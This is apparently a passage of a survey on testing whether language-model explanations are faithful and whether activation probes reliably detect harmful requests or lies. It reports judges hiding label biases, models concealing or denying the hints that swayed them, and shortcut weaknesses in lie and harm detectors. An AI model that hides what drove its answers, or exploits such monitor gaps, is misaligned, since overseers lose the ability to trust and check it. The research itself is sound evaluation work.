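DAGVUL's main benefit was fewer false alarms. The trained Qwen model identified the right cause for 11 fewer flaws than the untrained one, but its false alarms fell from 33 to 3. The Llama model identified more causes after DAGVUL training, but it identified just as many after training on ordinary written reasons. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from four fewer false alarms, a small difference on a test of this size. Without the category, it scored 61.1%, compared with 74.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's best method.

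For another published score, the researchers excluded answers without a valid explanation in the conclusion. When the flaw category was named, the trained Qwen model's reported recall was 72.09%. That corresponds to 31 of 43 flawed samples, so 14 of the 57 flawed samples appear to be missing. Counting those 14 as misses would lower the model's F1 from 77.5% to about 66%, below the 68.8% of the best comparison method for the same model.

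Lu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of two coding agents that could search the repository but had no special training. With the basic prompt, Anthropic's Claude Code scored 78.5% and OpenAI's Codex 81.4%, both higher than the 71.0% that DAGVUL reached with Qwen3-8B.

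## Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

A detector that names the documented cause of a software flaw may still have reached its verdict for another reason, such as the same code appearing in its training data.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) shows that the reason a model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. Language models compared two responses to the same request, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). The researchers then swapped the labels, and the judges consistently favored whichever response carried the newer date. Their written justifications never mentioned the dates and cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. Suppose response A is clearer than response B, and a judge picks A when it carries the newer date and writes "A is clearer". The reason is true and implies the verdict. But if the judge picks B after the labels are swapped, the date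 determined the verdict, because A is still clearer.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports similar results for six judge models and other labels, such as whether an expert or an unknown author wrote the response. The share of justifications that mentioned a label with strong effects was typically at or near zero. Some judges mentioned certain labels more often on factual questions than on creative writing.

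### Whether the reason implies the verdict

The simplest test of coherence is to show a reader only the rationale and have them guess the verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to judges that compared pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with a human preference and a written reason for each criterion. Annotators read a sample of 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the request or the responses, and named the preference each rationale expressed. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the annotators inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. In most of the remaining cases they couldn't tell.

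A judge can therefore argue clearly for a verdict that people reject. To find out whether coherence is any sign of a correct verdict, one also needs the figure for correct verdicts. An automatic version of the test, in which a language-inference model guesses the verdict, allows a rough comparison. It recovered the judge's own verdict from about 66% of the rationales for wrong verdicts, while the average across the twelve judges for all verdicts was about 72%. Coherence is a weak sign at best. Comparing the rationales with the annotators' reasons was more informative. Rationales for wrong verdicts scored 21 to 23 out of 100 for covering those reasons, and rationales for correct verdicts scored 36 to 39. ("Wrong" means here that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a second person had reviewed.)

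Some rationales pass the test only because they state the verdict. When Mikhailov and colleagues masked explicit statements of preference, the share of rationales for wrong verdicts that pointed to those verdicts fell only from 66% to 59% on the automatic test.

A rationale can also sound like support for a verdict while fitting the opposite one equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give the example of GPT-4 explaining whether a hotel review is truthful or deceptive. It cited the review's positive language as a reason for either verdict. To measure this, they compare a model's probabilities with and without the explanation. If q is the question, a the predicted answer, ¬a the opposite answer and e the explanation, then

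C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)].

The score is positive if the explanation moves the model towards its prediction and negative if it moves the model away. For example, if the probability of "truthful" rises from 0.80 to 0.90 when the model also receives its own explanation, the score is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81.

By this measure, 62% to 86% of the explanations from three fairly small language models were inconsistent with the predictions. The measure gives large negative scores to small drops in probability when the model is confident, which may account for part of that figure. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the score is −0.70, although few readers would call such an explanation inconsistent.

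Zhao and Daumé regard coherence as necessary for faithfulness, because a reason that supports both answers equally cannot explain why the model chose one of them. This argument is more convincing when the coherence score is based on the model's own probabilities than when it is based on an outside reader's judgment. If a classifier had learned to call reviews with semicolons deceptive, a faithful explanation would mention the semicolon, but no reader would infer "deceptive" from it.

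Coherence tests need no new runs of the model, so they suit old transcripts. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, built a scanner for this purpose with Inspect Scout. A judge compares a model's reasoning with its answer and looks for six faults, in this order:

- The reasoning restates the question or fills space without engaging with it.
- It argues in incompatible directions.
- It is incoherent and builds towards no conclusion.
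- It reaches one conclusion, and the answer is another.
- It raises specific considerations that the answer ignores.
- It is too thin to have led to such a specific answer.

Santano tested the scanner on 60 labelled transcripts, including real ones she had edited to introduce a fault. Overall precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.71, but the scanner found none of the five cases in which the reasoning supported incompatible conclusions.

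She then ran it on the transcripts of existing safety tests, where it flagged up to 26% of cases, depending heavily on the task. On open-ended moral questions, the rate was about 1% for both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On multiple-choice questions about stages of a model's training, it was 15% for DeepSeek and 26% for Gemini. Santano suspects that some models shorten or abandon their reasoning when they only have to give a letter. Some of the gaps for Gemini may also come from the transcripts, because Google provides a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

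### Whether the explanation mentions a hint

An experimenter who plants a misleading cue and sees the answer change knows one thing that influenced it. A hint-disclosure test checks whether the explanation mentions that influence:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint / all answers that the hint changed.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on language models in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified that choice in their explanations without mentioning the pattern.

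Later studies examined reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Santano cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, in which the written reasoning often revealed the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where the model had used it. She also cites a 2026 study by Walden and Wanner, in which models denied relying on hints even when asked directly.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates, but they depend on whether Claude Sonnet or a separate automatic pipeline marked the explanations.

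| Type of hint | Cases | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet | Disclosed, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first two types apply social pressure, and the last two offer the answer through a breach of the rules. If both methods marked the same cases, the overall disclosure rate is about 70% by one and 83% by the other. The methods also rank the hint types differently. Sycophancy hints had the second-lowest disclosure rate in Claude Sonnet's marking and the highest in the pipeline's, so it remains unclear from the study which hints models conceal most. Individual models sometimes fell far below these averages. By Claude Sonnet's marking, Step-3.5-Flash disclosed only 13.9% of the consistency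 hints that had influenced it.

Markers can disagree this much because a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. It might write "the user thinks it is B" and then argue for B on other grounds. A keyword search would count that as disclosure, but a strict marker would not, because the model gave a different reason for B.

The result also depends on which text the marker reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both its reasoning and its final answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A marker who read only the answers would find the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, compared with about 88% for one who read the reasoning. The study searched for keywords, so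 the 88% probably includes cases where the model mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence.

Judges can invent reasons for preferring one of two identical summaries. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tests judges of summaries by keeping the texts fixed while the accompanying cue is absent, true, flipped, irrelevant or revealed only afterwards. Cues about length and confidence changed both the verdicts and the explanations even when the two summaries were identical. Any explanation that credited one identical summary with better content or style was therefore unfounded.

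Disclosure rates have a loophole, because an explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every hint. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, close it by counting mentions that should not be there. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and record two things. I is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Their score is the correlation

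phi-CCT = corr(M, I).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 word insertions change the prediction, and that the explanation mentions the inserted word in 60 of those 100 cases. The disclosure rate is 60%. If the explanation also mentions the word in 540 of the other 900 cases, the rate is 60% whether or not the word changed the prediction, and the correlation is zero. If it mentions the word in only 90 of the 900, the correlation is 0.42. Comparing the two rates would also help in tests that use hints, since explanations that mention every hint don't show which ones changed the model's answer.

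Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger models were consistently more faithful by this score. Training models to follow instructions had no clear effect, and much of the difference between models with and without this training came from longer explanations. Longer explanations include more of the words that mattered and more of those that didn't. The test covers only single inserted words, so it doesn't show whether larger models are also more likely to acknowledge the social cues in the hint studies.

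### Removing the source that the reason cites

Planted hints reveal only the influences an experimenter thought to plant. Another approach is to test the reason the model gives. If the model claims it relied on a particular source, the experimenter can remove that source and see whether the verdict changes.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that combine pictures and text. Each model was given a picture of a situation and a written description of an action, and rated the action's moral acceptability from 1 to 5. In one example, an overheated person accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The action sounds risky from the text alone, but the picture shows a concerned adult in a public place in daylight. Human annotators rated the action as neutral and reported relying on both the text and the picture.

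The removal test has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and gives a rating.
2. A second model decides which source the reasoning makes necessary for that rating: the text, the image or both.
3. The experimenter replaces that source, using a grey patch for the image and a stock phrase for the text.
4. The first model rates the case again, and a change of at least one point counts as a shift.

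When the reasoning relied on both sources, replacing both shifted the rating in 64% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. When it relied on one source, replacing that source shifted the rating much less often for images than for text. Many ratings therefore stayed the same after the image that had supposedly decided them was replaced.

However, the comparison between image and text is uneven. The model can still rate the action without the image. The text describes the action, so removing it leaves the model nothing to rate, and a changed rating is unsurprising. A fairer comparison would remove the image in every case and check whether the rating changes more often when the reasoning cites the image than when it doesn't. If the two rates were equal, citing the image would be no evidence of what had produced the rating.

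Some of the unchanged ratings may also be consistent with the stated reasons. The text may have contained the same information as the picture, as "moving" and "superb" did in the film review. The second model may also have mislabelled the reasoning, since people agreed with its labels on only 71.5% of 200 examples. Park and colleagues therefore describe the result as a measure of sensitivity to the input and do not claim to have shown what the models relied on internally.

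They also found a mismatch that can be detected without removing any of the input. In cases where the annotators had relied at least partly on the picture, 54% to 79% of the models' rationales did not depend on the picture to justify the rating. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate even though it almost never invented visual details, so a model can describe a picture accurately and still argue from the text alone.

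The annotators may also be wrong when they report what influenced them. The removal test could be adapted for human graders, but a grader who has already seen the picture will remember it, so a second group would have to rate the cases without it. The test would then show how much the picture matters to people on average, but not whether one person's report was true.

*From Scoring to Explanations* applies the removal test to models that predict how expert observers scored transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons against a rubric for teaching quality. The researchers deleted either the sentences that language models cited in their rationales or the sentences picked by SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. Deleting SHAP's sentences typically changed the predictions more. It also affected models other than the one SHAP had analysed, whereas deleting the sentences cited in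 the rationales had little consistent effect.

SHAP has the same built-in advantage here as LIME had in the deletion tests on highlighted words. A small shift is also ambiguous, because a rationale may cite only two of the many good questions a teacher asked during the lesson.

### Cutting or editing the reasoning

An experimenter can also leave the input alone and change the reasoning. In a truncation test, the model has to answer after only part of its reasoning, or none, and the experimenter compares this answer with the one it gives after full reasoning. If the verdict is the same with no reasoning as with full reasoning in 92% of cases, the reasoning changed the verdict in only 8%. In an editing test, the experimenter alters a step, for example from "A exceeds the limit" to "A is within the limit", and lets the model continue. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend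 on that step, unless the model corrected the error later in its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. According to Santano's summary, how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially with the task and the size of the model.

Truncation measures whether the model needed the written steps to reach its answer. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may still be accurate, because a model may solve an easy question before it writes anything and then correctly describe how it did so, as a person can explain a sum after doing it in their head. A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was complete, because a model can depend on every step it wrote and still leave out the hint that led it to those steps.

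A crude version of the test compares judges that write a rationale before the verdict with judges that write none. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, asking for rationales lowered the average score by 1.5 points when the judge assessed each criterion separately and raised it by 1.4 points when it assessed all five together. Most of the 1.4-point gain came from three weak judges that gave readable verdicts more often when they had to write rationales, and six of the other nine got worse. The rationales may have changed individual verdicts in both directions, but they didn't reliably improve them.

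A judge may write down the evidence against its own verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) studied fact-checking judges that could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "insufficient". In one condition, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list available. The table covers claims that the dataset labels as conflicting but that the judge labeled "supported" or "refuted".

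| Judge | One-sided verdicts | Of those, with opposing evidence in the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

The judges typically overrode two items on the list that opposed their verdict. A reader who saw only the list would often have expected a different verdict.

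The judges may sometimes have had good reason to take a side, because opposing evidence can be weak. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. In a related test, a panel of three judges answered "refuted", and many people would probably agree. Xu does not report that people independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels.

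A separate check suggests that weak evidence does not explain most of the cases. Xu took verdicts from a condition without the lists and asked the same judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, requiring a quoted passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, the rates were only 7.5% and 11.6%. These two judges could therefore usually recognise the conflict when asked, but that doesn't prove they had considered it when they gave the verdict. The other two judges often failed to recognise conflicts they had reported earlier, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

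Xu also checked whether the probability of the verdict word showed any uncertainty. For the one judge tested, the chosen word had a median probability of 1.000 across 279 responses, and the lowest was 0.99998. The judge had already reached its verdict in the reasoning, and the last word only repeated it. A truncation test therefore has to cut the reasoning before it first reveals the verdict.

### Predicting the model's other answers

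A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Researchers call this *simulatability*, and the basic measure is

gain = accuracy of predictions made with the explanation − accuracy of predictions made without it.

If a model's explanation for its "pneumonia" verdict is a shadow in the lower right lung, an observer would expect a different verdict on the same scan without the shadow. If the model relied on the metal token instead, it will answer "pneumonia" again, and the explanation will have made the observer's prediction worse. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) cites research in which explanations often did not accurately describe how a model behaves on similar inputs.

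Zhao and Daumé replace the observer with a second language model, the student, which learns to imitate the model under test, the teacher. The student trains on the teacher's answers and explanations, then predicts the teacher's answers to new questions. It sees no explanations at this stage, because one such as "the review is vague and exaggerated" would reveal the answer. When Zhao and Daumé trained the model that wrote the explanations to write more coherent ones, the students' performance improved by 1.5% to 9.7%.

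Such a gain may come from the student learning the task rather than learning about the teacher. The teachers scored about 94% on hotel reviews and 93% on product reviews, so a student that became good at spotting fake reviews would agree with them most of the time. An expert who had never used the teacher could write explanations that helped in the same way. Cases the teacher gets wrong would be a better test, because general knowledge of the task leads the student away from the teacher's answer there.

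### Whether unfaithful explanations are still useful

Researchers disagree about how useful an explanation is if it may not describe what produced the verdict. One argument in its favor is that people can check whether the stated reason is correct. A developer who is given the correct cause of a software flaw can fix the code, regardless of how the model found that cause.

Patil's experiment gives this view some support. DeepSeek-R1 classified film reviews, news articles and short encyclopedic descriptions and explained each label. Patil also trained simple word-based classifiers and used them to find the words in each text that counted for or against the predicted label. Explanations of wrong labels mentioned more of the words that counted against the label than explanations of correct labels did. A reader might therefore spot some errors from the explanations alone.

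The reference in this experiment was an outside classifier, so the result doesn't show that the explanations were faithful. The result may also be partly due to the texts. When the model calls a negative film review positive, the words that count against "positive" are probably prominent, so almost any explanation that quotes the review will include some of them.

The opposing argument is that a model's reasoning isn't evidence about the model if it is unconnected to the answer. Santano makes this point about safety tests. An evaluator may credit a model with weighing the ethics of a request because its reasoning discusses them, although the model would have given the same answer without that discussion. The judges that followed the date labels pose a further problem, because even a careful reader couldn't have found the dates in their justifications.

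Much of the disagreement comes from using explanations for different purposes. A reader can catch a false statement or a gap in an argument, and for this it hardly matters how the explanation was produced. Finding an influence that the explanation leaves out requires experiments on the input, the reasoning or the model's internal activations. Reading is more useful when models tend to state their influences, as the open-weight models did in their reasoning, but this may change from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

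An experiment can also directly measure how useful explanations are in practice. One group of checkers receives only the verdicts, another receives the verdicts with explanations, and the experimenter counts the wrong verdicts each group catches and the correct ones it rejects. Both counts are necessary because a coherent explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. If the group with explanations accepts more correct verdicts and more wrong ones, the explanations have made checkers more trusting without making them better at telling the two apart.

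## Detectors that read a model's internal activations

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record these numbers and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on them. Developers hope probes can detect harmful requests, or false statements that aren't evident from the model's written answer. But like any other classifier, a probe can be right for the wrong reasons.

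### Training a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own activation, a list of d numbers h_1 to h_d. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them:

score = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + … + w_dh_d + b,

and predicts one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Training a probe to detect harmful requests takes four steps:

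1. Collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on each request and save the activation at one layer and one token. Many researchers choose the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole request.
3. Adjust the weights and the constant b until the scores separate the two labels.
4. Test the probe on requests held back from training.

The probe's high accuracy in the last step shows that something in the activations correlates with the label, but activations also carry information about a text's topic, length and wording. If every harmful request in the data begins with "How to" and no harmless one does, the probe can be right every time by detecting those words. Its accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found, since the probe is a separate program that the researcher added afterwards without changing the model.

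### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the task itself, with little help from the model. Probing research began with grammar, where a typical task is to label words as nouns, verbs or other parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises the label "verb" for the word "walk". Such a probe only needs the activation to identify the word, so its success doesn't show whether the model represents grammar.

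Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed measuring this with a *control task*. The experimenter gives every distinct word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. A probe can learn these only by memorising them, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

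In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method predicted parts of speech with 94.28% accuracy and random labels with 74.48% accuracy. The difference, 19.80 points, is its selectivity. A probe that scored 90% on parts of speech and 40% on random labels would be less accurate but far more selective, so its success would be better evidence about the model.

Accuracy and selectivity can lead to different conclusions about where a model stores information. In an early language model called ELMo, probes on the first layer labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but Hewitt and Liang found that the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. They also found that linear probes were about as accurate on this task as small neural networks, and more selective.

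*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorises does best. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. A random label depends only on which word it belongs to, and activations do contain that information. Selectivity ranked the paper's method worst of those it compared, but its other tests contradicted that ranking.

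A more serious limitation for detectors is that a control task exposes memorisation but not shortcuts. If the labels on the "How to" requests were random, the opening words would no longer predict them, and the probe would do no better than guessing on new requests. Its selectivity would be close to 50 points, although it had learned nothing about harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the target property, but in this case they would encode the first two words.

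A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can design a control to test for it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position. One control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and label but removed any other. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

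Those figures are differences in *AUROC*, a common measure of detector performance. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen case of one label a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every pair in the wrong order gets 0.

### Testing detectors of harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Cheng Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran several tests on probes that detect harmful requests. They trained each probe on the last token's activation in the last layer, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the range of accuracy across models and datasets for each test.

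| Test material | Correct label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from the training collections | Both | Over 98% |
| Harmless requests from another collection (Dolly) | Harmless | 79–95% |
| Harmful requests from another collection (HarmBench) | Harmful | 0–31% |
| Harmful requests from another collection (AdvBench) | Harmful | 0.4–43% |
| Harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones | Harmless | 8–37% |
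| The same rewritten requests, paraphrased | Harmless | 83–100% |

The result in the first row had made such probes look reliable. On harmful requests from other collections, the same probes missed more than half of the cases, and one missed all of them. We can't tell from these figures whether the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. If every score in a new collection is lower than in the training data, accuracy at the old cut-off drops sharply even when the ranking is unchanged. A developer could fix that by moving the cut-off, so it would help to have the AUROC, which measures the ranking.

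The researchers tested whether the original task required activations by training a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on new requests from the training collections, usually above 95%. As with other weak-input baselines, this shows that a shortcut works on the data, but not that the probes used it.

The rewritten requests test the probes directly. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent but kept the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The paper is ambiguous about how the probes were scored on these rewrites. One passage treats low accuracy as a failure to distinguish the rewrites from harmful requests, another suggests that a probe sensitive to harm should score low, and a table caption describes the accuracy as high. The later paraphrasing experiment resolves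 the ambiguity because it counts "harmless" as the correct label. An accuracy of 8% therefore means the probe wrongly flagged 92% of the harmless rewrites as harmful.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, changing their wording but not their harmless content, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The difference must therefore come from the wording. The experiment did not test paraphrases of the original harmful requests. If the probes classify almost anything with unfamiliar wording as harmless, as the results on other collections suggest, they would probably miss many of those paraphrases.

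Individual words also misled the probes. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Changing the layer or the type of probe didn't solve the problem. On three of the models, probes trained on the first, middle and last layers all detected fewer than half of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

Cheng Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing, but their results also allow a narrower conclusion, that the probes may have learned something other than harmfulness because their training data rewarded it. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections, so they could make the distinction on this material. The four collections did not include the rewrites, however, so the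 models might also have relied partly on wording. Lie detectors can be used to test whether better training data would help.

### A stress test for lie detectors

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. A system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) told the model which character to play. Three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once in character and once as "a helpful assistant", giving 8,916 responses. For example, the assistant said the 1969 Moon landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it.

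Most of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on these responses with Llama 3.3 70B. However, every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the character's prompt, a method they call *shared-persona prefill*. The flat-earther's prompt now came before both the statement that the Earth is round and the statement that it is flat.

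They also built three sets of paired answers in which another property pointed the opposite way from truth:

- *Likelihood.* Language models usually find true statements more probable than false ones. Here the model took part in a quiz that awarded points for wrong answers, and its earlier answers were mostly wrong. In all 100 pairs, the false answer became the more probable one.
- *Persona belief.* The prompt stated that a character called Nora privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13, and that the reply could agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicted her belief.
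- *Compliance.* The prompt required an answer in a particular kind of bracket. For 7 + 6, the true answer broke the rule, "(13)", and the false answer followed it, "[11]".

The table lists each probe by its training material and gives its AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the eight earlier probes appears in two versions, because the researchers adapted it to conversations.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
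|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in conversation format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
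| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

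Every earlier probe has an AUROC below 0.5 on at least one of the last three tests. Scores near zero are more informative than scores near 0.5, which guessing would produce. A probe that scores 0.032 on compliance ranks a false answer in the right brackets above a true answer in the wrong ones about 97% of the time, so it reliably detects the brackets or something that goes with them.

Placing an answer after a prompt that wouldn't normally produce it could confuse a probe even if the probe doesn't rely on a shortcut. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false answer is the unusual one. The average AUROC of all ten probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 under the shared persona. Unusual combinations of prompt and answer therefore can't account for the whole drop, because the probes did worse when the true answer was the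 unusual one.

The same training data can produce different shortcuts in different models. The probe that scored 0.032 on compliance with Llama scored 0.989 with Gemma 3. The three tests don't cover every misleading cue. With Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three with scores of at least 0.990, but its AUROC was only 0.171 under the shared persona, possibly because a model playing a flat-earther would answer "yes" to "Did you lie?" after stating that the Earth is round.

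The researchers' own probe shows how much the training data matter. They first trained it on simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, then added questions where the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data included both answers to each added question, with the obedient answer labelled false and the other labelled true. Adding these questions raised the compliance score from 0.105, for the conversation-format probe in the second row, to 1.000, and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to about 0.975. A version trained without the chemical symbols did just as well.

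The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance were expected, because the researchers had chosen training examples that broke those two links. The result on persona belief is stronger evidence, because none of the training examples involved a character with false beliefs. With the two Gemma models, the new probe had an AUROC of at least 0.900 both with separate prompts and under the shared persona. It did worst on fictional characters, and its AUROC fell to 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter with Gemma 3. The study also used only single questions and answers, whereas models that drift into a character often do so over a long conversation.

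### What counts as a lie

Lying is commonly defined as stating something one believes to be false. It isn't obvious how this applies to a system that can play both a climate scientist and a conspiracy theorist. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) object that researchers use words such as "deception" without an agreed meaning, and that a probe's correlation with such a label may reflect role-play or other surface cues.

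They demonstrated this by running two existing deception probes on responses they labelled honest. Some were sarcastic, some came from a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and in others an actor rehearsed a student's made-up excuse. The probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these three kinds of response, but fewer than 36% of those in which the model translated or paraphrased someone else's deceptive line. When the model played a medieval peasant who didn't know their statements were false, one probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other flagged 4%.

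Whether a detector is wrong to flag a statement depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's *default belief*, which they define as what the helpful assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question to check for consistency, and dropped questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. By this definition, a false claim about the Eiffel Tower in "Wrong Answers Only" is a lie. Gupta and colleagues label the same claim honest because nobody is trying to mislead anyone, so flagging it would be an error under their definition.

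The objection therefore counts against broad claims about "lie detectors" more than against testing them. A study can state which responses count as lies, label them accordingly and measure how often the detector agrees with the labels. Gupta and colleagues suggest this, giving the example of defining deception as making false statements that increase reward while the model has access to the correct information. The definition still has to suit the purpose. Defining lies by default belief suits a developer who wants to protect users from false content, whatever produced it, but not one who wants to separate attempts to mislead from harmless fiction. The study's labels also don't cover questions that the assistant gets wrong.

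A single detector may not suit every purpose. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on a model's activations after contrasting instructions, such as to pretend to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. On one dataset, in which prompts pressured the model to lie about known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, while a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

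The standard probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the test results, so this figure is an upper bound. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and choose probes to match.

### Editing activations to test what a model uses

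If a probe can detect the right answer in a model's activations, the model may still ignore that information. To find out, an experimenter can edit the activations while the model is running and check whether the verdict changes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, did this with 41 judges that compared pairs of answers. They used three kinds of edit:

- *Patching* copies an activation from a run on one case into a run on another.
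- *Ablation* removes a component of the model or one direction from an activation. If u is a direction of length 1, the edited activation is h − (h·u)u.
- *Steering* pushes the activation along a direction, giving h + αu, where α sets the size of the push.

The researchers first looked for information in the judges' activations that the verdicts didn't reflect. On a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. But choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time on this benchmark. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probe, its accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels.

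Nearly half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore disappeared with the surface features. The rest may reflect the quality of the answers or unmeasured surface features.

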